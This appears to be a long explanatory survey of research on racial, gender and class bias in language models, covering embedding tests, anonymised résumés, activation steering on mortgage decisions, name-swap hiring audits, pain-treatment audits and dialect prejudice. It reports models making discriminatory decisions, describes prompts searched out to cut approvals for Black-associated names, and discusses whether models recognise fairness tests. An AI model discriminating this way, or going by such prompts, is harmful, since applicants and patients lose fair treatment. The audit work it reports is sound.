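X-ray models encode race and sex but do not necessarily rely on them, and the same distinction applies to language models. A practical question for employers is how much a CV still reveals about an applicant after the name is removed.

Research on encoding in text began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Current language models compute a new list for every word in every context, but many methods for examining them come from research on the older embeddings.

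### Gender as a direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each word as 300 numbers. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's gives a direction. The direction from "woman" to "man" is roughly the same as the one from "queen" to "king", so arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to..." with "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "homemaker".

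That famous example isn't typical of the 150 analogies a program generated for "she" and "he". Ten people rated each analogy, and at least half the raters considered 29 of them stereotyped and 72, such as "queen" and "king", appropriate.

To find a general gender direction, the team took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences.

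The occupations closest to "she" on the line between "she" and "he" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". An occupation's position on this line had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped the job was, and 0.81 with its position on the same line in a second embedding, built from web pages by a different method.

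"Male nurse" is more common in text than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting these phrases would therefore link "nurse" more closely with men. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to female words because training draws on all the contexts in which a word appears.

Gender also affects the distances between words that don't refer to it. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. They proposed removing that direction from gender-neutral words.

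### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair groups with ideas, such as women with family. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the test to embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

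The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

The effect size is then

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across all target words

Here is the calculation with invented similarities:

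| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The men's average is 0.15 and the women's is −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.11, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

A permutation test regroups the names in every possible way to check whether chance could explain the result. Four names can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the original grouping gives a difference as large as 0.20. The p-value is therefore 1/6, so even this large effect is not statistically significant with four names; real tests use longer lists.

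Caliskan and colleagues found that an embedding trained on web text reproduced several human biases, including links between female names and family and between African American names and unpleasant words. The version of the word lists in *Mind Your Bias* (2022) includes "jail" and "poverty" among the unpleasant words. A strong link between African American names and these words could therefore come partly from hostility towards Black Americans and partly from how often texts discuss imprisonment and poverty among them.

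The effect size, d, is also easy to misread. It measures how cleanly the groups separate rather than how strong the associations are, so it would still be 1.8 if every value of s in the table were a tenth as large. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that the distribution of word vectors alone might produce the effect.

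### Identifying people from anonymised résumés

Many employers remove names from applications before screening them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could still identify applicants' gender and ethnicity without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian women or men.

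They measured recovery with F1, which balances precision (the share of "Malay" answers that are correct) against recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Averaged across groups, the models' F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. The clues were deliberately stereotypical, such as volunteering at a mosque, so ethnicity and gender may be harder to infer from real résumés.

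The team then removed the clues from one model's input in a fixed order, starting with hobbies and ending with languages:

| Clues left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

With four equal groups, a model that gave the same answer for everyone would score 0.10 for ethnicity, so 0.130 means that almost no clues to ethnicity remained. But the team had already removed the other clues before it removed languages, so the experiment shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, not that they are necessary.

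*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language. The models had to choose among five backgrounds for each applicant or answer that they could not tell. They identified the right background 75.7% of the time overall and every time when the clues were strong. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Deleting the language field is therefore not enough to hide an applicant's background, and a test that uses only obvious clues cannot distinguish between models.

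The two studies differ on whether these clues affect hiring. In Tan and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average when models gave no explanation. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian clues generally ranked above those with Malay or Indian clues. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening and estimated that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was under 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. However, most models shortlisted everyone, so the test had little chance of detecting a gap.

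Chen and Xiao also showed how a test can create an apparent gap. When they made models choose between two résumés, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which resembles severe discrimination. The models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. This doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' result, because their models could already declare ties and saw each pair in both orders. Tan and colleagues did include different languages in their résumés and test more models, including proprietary ones.

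A language model can also add clues that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each with 40 German or Turkish names. They removed the names, converted gendered job titles to shared forms, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUROC for gender | AUROC for ethnicity |
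|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The strongest clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered equivalents, "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", and the classifier detected this preference even after the team had merged the two gendered words. Predictions of ethnicity were close to chance on average, but an individual résumé could reveal it, for example by listing Turkish as a mother tongue. The study did not test whether any of these clues changed hiring decisions.

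### Activation steering

Researchers use activation steering to test whether such information can affect a model's decisions. They shift the model's internal state in a particular direction and check whether the output changes.

After each layer of a language model, the internal state contains a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the internal states for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They add the resulting steering vector while the model processes a new prompt:

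new state = old state + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. The later layers then run as usual. If the output changes, those layers respond to that direction.

Unlike the removal test on X-ray embeddings, steering often adds far more of a signal than any real input would contain.

### Equal lending decisions, unequal internal states

In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England applied steering to mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They created 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two applications received different decisions in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the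 Black-associated one.

The average difference between the internal states for the two groups nevertheless grew from almost zero in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. At its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the internal state.

The researchers used this difference as a steering vector, at strengths (α) from 5 to 40. At the highest strength, pushing the middle layers towards the Black-associated average turned almost all of 32 approvals for white-associated names into denials. The reverse push did not turn many denials for Black-associated names into approvals.

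As a placebo, they built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors were shorter and reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original effect was not just due to changing a name. But the researchers do not report rescaling the vectors to equal length. At the same α, a shorter vector gives a weaker push, so the placebo does not fully separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length.

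Other models gave different results. Qwen2.5-14B also made nearly equal decisions, but steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of the result for Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B often stopped giving coherent answers under steering. The experiments therefore don't show that the models share a tendency to associate Black applicants with risk.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that post-training suppresses the racial signal instead of removing it, although they acknowledge they have not isolated the effect of post-training. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that post-training can also change the internal representation. When models had to describe their own embeddings of "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts, a post-trained model gave 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the version without post-training.

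### Perceived expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction in a model's internal states that represents a person's competence. They took the average internal state for sentences in which the user claims expertise and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." A person's expertise score is how far the model's internal state lies along that direction.

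Steering along it changed how often models recommended hiring applicants for an IT job:

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No steering | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between Black and white women and men. The main text reports that internal signals still differed between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant difference in expertise scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a hidden bias, though it shows that the direction can affect decisions.

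The evidence is stronger for another task, in which users asked work-related questions and mentioned their gender, race or income. These details changed the expertise scores, but not always in line with common prejudices. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Stating a relevant occupation generally narrowed the differences.

Race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers, but the models generally gave simpler answers to people who said they had a low income. The researchers could therefore find a class difference without examining the model's internal state.

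### Race and interest rates

Models do not always give equal outputs for different social groups. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) asked five models available in July 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applications. Each application appeared twice, once with the applicant's race given as Black and once as white. A second test replaced race with a university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, which has few Black students.

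The table shows how much more the models charged applicants labelled as Black or as Howard graduates. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Model | Race stated | University stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 basis points | 4 basis points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

On the simulation's average loan of $285,000, 16 basis points would add about $450 to the first year's interest. The gaps depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included only a credit score and race, Command R's rates were 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants.

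The researchers traced race inside the models by comparing internal states for sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". The resulting race direction was prominent in some early layers when Mistral set an interest rate, and mainly in the last few layers when it decided whether to approve a loan. The universities' names also produced strong signals along this direction, so the model encoded them partly as information about race. However, 99% of Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the difference in interest rates could also reflect religion.

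Steering against the race direction reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by roughly 70% at most. This links the direction to a disparity that existed without steering, which the Bank of England study could not do. But the researchers chose the steering strength that produced the smallest gap in their simulated data. They could also choose zero, so the measured gap could only shrink or stay the same, and the reduction might be smaller for new applicants.

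### From an internal direction to a real risk

If a model's decisions are equal until someone steers it, steering does not show that it discriminates in ordinary use. Changing the name on an application tests the model at the strength that occurs naturally, equivalent on average to steering at α = 1, and it barely affected Gemma's approvals. The weakest steering that Tripathy and Buckmann tried was five times as strong, and the strongest added a vector about 40% of the size of the model's internal state.

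Suppose a model approves a loan when its score is above zero, and a Black-associated name lowers the score by 0.05. An applicant who would otherwise score 1.5 still gets the loan. The name changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise score between 0 and 0.05. If researchers steer the model 40 times as strongly as the name does, the score falls by 2 and the model denies the first applicant's loan. Real models may not respond in proportion to the strength of the steering, so researchers cannot calculate the name's ordinary effect by dividing the steered effect by 40.

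Steering is also an unlikely way to attack a lender, because anyone able to edit its model's internal state could probably change the decisions directly. Ordinary changes to the system are a more realistic concern, because they could make the model use information that previously had little effect.

Instructions are one such change. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without mentioning race. These are the best prompts from four searches:

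| What the prompt asked for | White-associated names approved | Black-associated names approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including the name | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| A good match between name and location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| A familiar, low-risk profile | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The largest gaps came from prompts that told the model to consider the name. The search was designed to find biased prompts, so the table does not show how often lenders would write one by accident. But a lender could plausibly ask for applicants who resemble its past successful borrowers, and an audit of the original prompt would not detect the resulting gap. Testing the new prompt with matched applications would detect the gap without access to the model's internal state.

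Further training can also change decisions. In the study, adjusting 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion weights using 500 pairs of applications made it reject people with Black-associated names. This shows that the model can distinguish the names, but it isn't evidence of existing bias, because the model was explicitly trained to reject these applicants. A lender that trained a model on its past discriminatory decisions might produce a similar result unintentionally, but the study did not test this.

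Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require companies to show that steering along racial or gender directions does not systematically change decisions. Such a test could identify models that need closer checks, but it would be a poor pass-or-fail rule because it could fail a model that treats real applicants equally. Llama's incoherent answers also show that a lack of reliable reversals does not prove a model is fair.

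Sometimes a model's internal representations affect people without passing through its usual output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that process both pictures and text. When a person's gender was unclear from a picture, the models' embeddings associated jobs such as florist and nurse with women, but some or most of the models answered "male" when forced to choose. Image search, ranking and screening programs often use embeddings directly, which bypasses the stage where post-training controls the answer. An auditor would need to test these programs' rankings, because a fair answer from the chatbot would not show that the rankings were fair.

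## Controlled experiments that change only a name

Unlike steering, a correspondence experiment changes a signal of ordinary strength, such as the name on an application, and checks whether the decision changes. Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone used it on language models, so the models' results can be compared with those of people.

### What human employers did

In the best-known American experiment, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The experiment ran from July 2001 to May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. The researchers used birth certificates to find names much more common among either Black or white babies. They then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name,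 and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not perceive as Black. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé carried a white-sounding name for some employers and a Black-sounding name for others.

Applicants with white-sounding names received one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names one for about every 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would have. Stronger résumés raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with white-sounding names, but by less for those with Black-sounding names.

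*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger experiment, with over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the contact rate for Black-sounding names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost.

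Companies contacted women and men at about the same rate on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women. Individual companies can therefore discriminate even when the average gap across companies is zero.

### One yes-or-no question for fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) applied the same method to fourteen language models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, the researchers wrote four pairs of applicant profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. That made 24,024 pairs per model. Each model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero, so that each model always gave its most likely answer.

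These are the results for two of the models:

| Decision within a pair | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both names | 22,628 | 21,221 |
| Yes only for the white-sounding name | 953 | 1,382 |
| Yes only for the Black-sounding name | 443 | 1,421 |
| Gap in favour of white-sounding names | 2.12 points | −0.16 points |

Pairs with the same decision add equally to both groups' callback rates, so the gap comes entirely from the other pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, those 1,396 pairs split 953 to 443, which gives a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%. If neither group had an advantage, they would split roughly in half, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

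GPT-oss-120b gave different answers within a pair twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences went in each direction nearly equally often, so its tiny average gap does not mean that the names had no effect on its answers. Some of the differences may be random, though, because a hosted model's answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white-sounding names. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no statistically significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

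GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost identical to the human one, but the callback rates are very different. The model gave callbacks to 91% of applicants, so the gap is only about 2% of that rate. The gap is larger relative to rejections, since the model rejected about 8% of applicants with white-sounding names and 10% of those with Black-sounding names.

Asking for a one-word answer at zero temperature can also hide differences in how a model treats two names. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for Emily and 70% for Lakisha. At zero temperature it answers yes for both, and the test records no difference. Asking each question many times at a higher temperature, or recording the probabilities, would reveal the gap. The test also used a single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in models that offered it.

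GPT-oss-120b selected 13% of applicants for callbacks in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions and postings were the same. Something other than the mix of names must have affected its answers. Such details may also affect a model's gap in percentage points, because they determine how many applicants are close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision.

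### Rating, deciding and ranking

Three months later, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the format of the question affects the result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

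The researchers put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four. The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, in all three fields and all three formats, for a total of 36 comparisons. Even if no real gaps existed, about two of the 36 would probably be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, none of the comparisons showed a statistically significant gap.

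In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale. That is about half the advantage in the aid benchmark, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to slightly above the benchmark's figure. The models shortlisted Black and white applicants at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time, which the instructions allowed. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Identical qualifications were therefore enough to explain the ties, without assuming that the models had spotted a test of racial bias and hidden a preference.

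The researchers therefore disguised the test by making the four candidates differ in quality as well. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place on the list. No single ranking looks like a test of race, but averaging over many can reveal a racial preference.

To test whether the disguise worked, the researchers started a new session, showed the models the requests they had received earlier, and asked what the requests were for. When answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the undisguised rankings as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When the question was multiple-choice, those figures rose to 100% and 70%. However, the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of placebo rankings, in which all the names came from the same group, so the multiple-choice format was evidently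 prompting that answer.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 in standardised units. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 in the same units. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that list position matters more than race or gender, but in these rankings it seems to matter at least about as much.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in one of their checks. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points relative to white applicants. But the check had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, these already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. When they compared similar applications, the effect of the wording was about 0.01 points. Researchers who intend to change only the name need to verify that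 they did so in every subset of the data.

### What the null result leaves open

Finding no gap is evidence only against gaps the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings and recovered most of the two larger ones, but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero.

The largest ranking penalty in the aid benchmark was 0.067 places, or one place in every 15 rankings. For hiring, the researchers added thousands of rankings until they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They did not do this for lending or triage. The lending rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places, or about one place in eight rankings, and the triage rankings only gaps of at least 0.232, or about one in four. A penalty as large as the one in the aid benchmark could therefore go undetected in either field.

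The study also allowed ties, so it does not show what happens when an employer requires a strict ranking. It used short prompts, mostly without step-by-step reasoning, and only 12 profiles per field.

### Salaries and gendered wording

A model can shortlist women and men equally and still suggest different pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues tested for such pay differences in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), using 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models, including the now outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

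Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

These versions differed in more than the name, though. A man's résumé might say "Mr.", "he/him" and "decisive", and a woman's "Mrs.", "she/her" and "empathetic". To separate the two kinds of cue, the team took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and the reverse. These are the increases in estimated salary for models in the ordinary recruiter's role:

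| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

The −0.41% for GPT-4o mini is not statistically significant. In the senior expert's role, only Llama gave significantly more for the male name, title and pronouns (1.99%), but all four models gave more for the male-coded wording.

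The wording effect is hard to interpret because some of the male-coded phrases, such as "senior manager", suggest a more senior job, for which a higher salary estimate is not obviously biased. Still, when both versions used the same leadership phrase, the salary gap remained positive for every model and role, although it was clearly above zero in only six of the ten cases. If real women and men describe similar work differently, a model that estimates higher salaries for male-coded wording would estimate lower salaries for women, and a test that changes only names would not detect this.

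The same models suggested jobs for each candidate, and the lists for the male and female versions shared few titles. Almost all of this difference was random, according to a check the team ran with GPT-4o mini and eight résumés. Two answers to exactly the same prompt differed about as much as the answers for the male and female versions. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the top five titles scored 0.517 for the repeated prompt and 0.527 for the male and female versions.

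### Race, sex and pain relief

Young and Matthews measured this randomness throughout their November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In the United States, doctors give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than they give white patients, and a model could learn to do the same from medical text.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 50 cases written by a clinical expert and six they wrote themselves. Each patient appeared as a woman and as a man of each of four races, identified either by an explicit label such as "Black woman" or by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment, including whether to offer an opioid, a type of strong painkiller.

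None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. There is good evidence that any gaps in pain ratings are small, because on the 50 expert-written cases the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because in some comparisons on the same cases they could not rule out a gap of about 16 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. On the six other cases, gaps of about 20 points in recommendations for strong opioids remained possible.

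Six differences did survive a less strict correction within individual models. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race explicitly. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

The researchers also asked each question several times without changing it. One small model, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating in about 35% of the repeat comparisons on the six cases. Across the study, changing a patient's race or sex altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did. An auditor who only counted changed answers could have mistaken this variation for widespread discrimination.

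Using only one name per group can also create a false result. Gemma 3 gave patients called Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of any name. Patients in the other groups averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other white male name. A test that used only Greg Baker would have suggested that the model rates white men's pain lower than everyone else's. The model seems to have responded to something about that one name, although the researchers did not test this formally.

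The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. On the expert-written cases, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose for a white man ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

### Why the studies disagree

Newer models are part of the explanation. Earlier researchers used the same pain cases and found racial and gender gaps in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gao and colleagues found that the hiring gap reversed after GPT-3.5-turbo, and they suggest changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after post-training, and they tested only one older model.

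*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and found that the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. A preference for women therefore did not begin with the models of 2024, which also makes a sharp change between model generations less likely.

Whether an audit finds bias against men or women can also depend on whether it tests hiring decisions or salaries. The models in that study mostly rated women as better qualified and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average.

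Studies also signal identity in different ways, which can affect their results. In the pain audit, the tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher was weaker when only a name indicated race. A model may also respond differently to dialect or a mention of disability than to a name.

Studies also disagree because they word their questions differently. When Keita and colleagues told models to base the salary on the name only, while still showing them the whole résumé, the gender gap widened in eight of ten cases. This instruction may have led the models to rely on the name, so the larger gap is weak evidence about ordinary use. Adding realistic details to a prompt can also bring back a bias that did not appear with a simpler prompt.

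How a company runs a model can also change the model's recommendations. Young and Matthews compared a compressed local copy of Gemma 3 with a more precise copy of the same weights on a commercial service. The commercial copy recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, though racial and gender gaps did not change detectably. A published audit of a model may therefore not apply to an employer's or hospital's use of it, so each needs to test the model with its own prompts and settings.

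### The dispute over what a name changes

Critics of name experiments argue that changing a name cannot show what would have happened to the same applicant if they had been of another race. They say researchers cannot separate race from the rest of a person's life, because it can affect where people grow up, which schools they attend and how earlier employers treated them. A Black applicant and a white applicant with identical résumés may have overcome very different obstacles to build them. On this view, there is no answer to what "the same person" would be like with another race.

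Names also carry other information, especially about class. An employer who rejects Lakisha might be reacting to race, to an assumption that she grew up poor, or to both. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this and found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who had chosen it. A wealthier address also helped applicants with Black-sounding names no more than it helped other applicants, which would be surprising if employers had mainly been worried about class.

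That evidence concerns human employers more than twenty years ago, and language models may associate names with class differently. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they cannot separate race from class in their experiment. Models also may not infer race from an application as researchers intend. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in complete profiles, the models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for white versions, where they usually answered that they could not tell. A comparison between Black and white versions may therefore partly compare a profile that signals a group with one that seems to signal none.

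The main defence of name experiments is that they only have to show that employers treat applicants unequally because of what their names signal, and do not have to isolate race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, their results are about the "racial soundingness of names". Kline and colleagues argue that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race or sex influence the decision has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. This answers fairly well the objection that race cannot be separated from the rest of a person's life, because an applicant can lose an interview over her name whether or not that separation is possible.

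It is a weaker answer to the objection about class. If an employer reacted only to signs of poverty, the applicant would still lose the interview, but she might have to argue disparate impact instead, because American federal law does not list class as a protected attribute.

A model can pass this kind of test and still disadvantage some groups, because the test holds everything except the name constant. For example, a model that marks down every gap in a work history would score identical résumés from Emily and Lakisha the same. It could still reject more women and disabled people, because they are more likely to have taken time away from work.

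## Controlled experiments with dialect, disability, class and caste

A dialect signals identity as a name does, but to change it researchers have to rewrite the whole text while keeping its meaning. Linguists already had a method for such comparisons, the matched-guise test, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements should come from how it was expressed.

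### The first matched-guise tests of language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to 12 language models. Without mentioning race, they prompted the models with tweets in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, the tweets begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

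The team inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words. For matched pairs, a word's association with the dialect is

average of log (probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after one tweet and 0.2% after its translation, the ratio is 2 and its natural log is 0.69. An average log ratio of zero means no association.

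The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In studies from 1933 and 1951, Americans had put the same three among their top five adjectives for African Americans. When the prompt named African Americans directly, the models' adjectives were much more favourable.

The models also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the figures show an association that could affect decisions but don't measure how often it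 would.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with text containing random noise, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the stereotypes. Larger models processed African American English better but showed stronger prejudice against it.

The team examined post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

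| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

### Dialect in newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both African American English and standard English. Törnberg measured the gap between the dialects as the share of "yes" answers for African American English minus the share for standard English.

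| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 points | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 | 11 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 | 9 |

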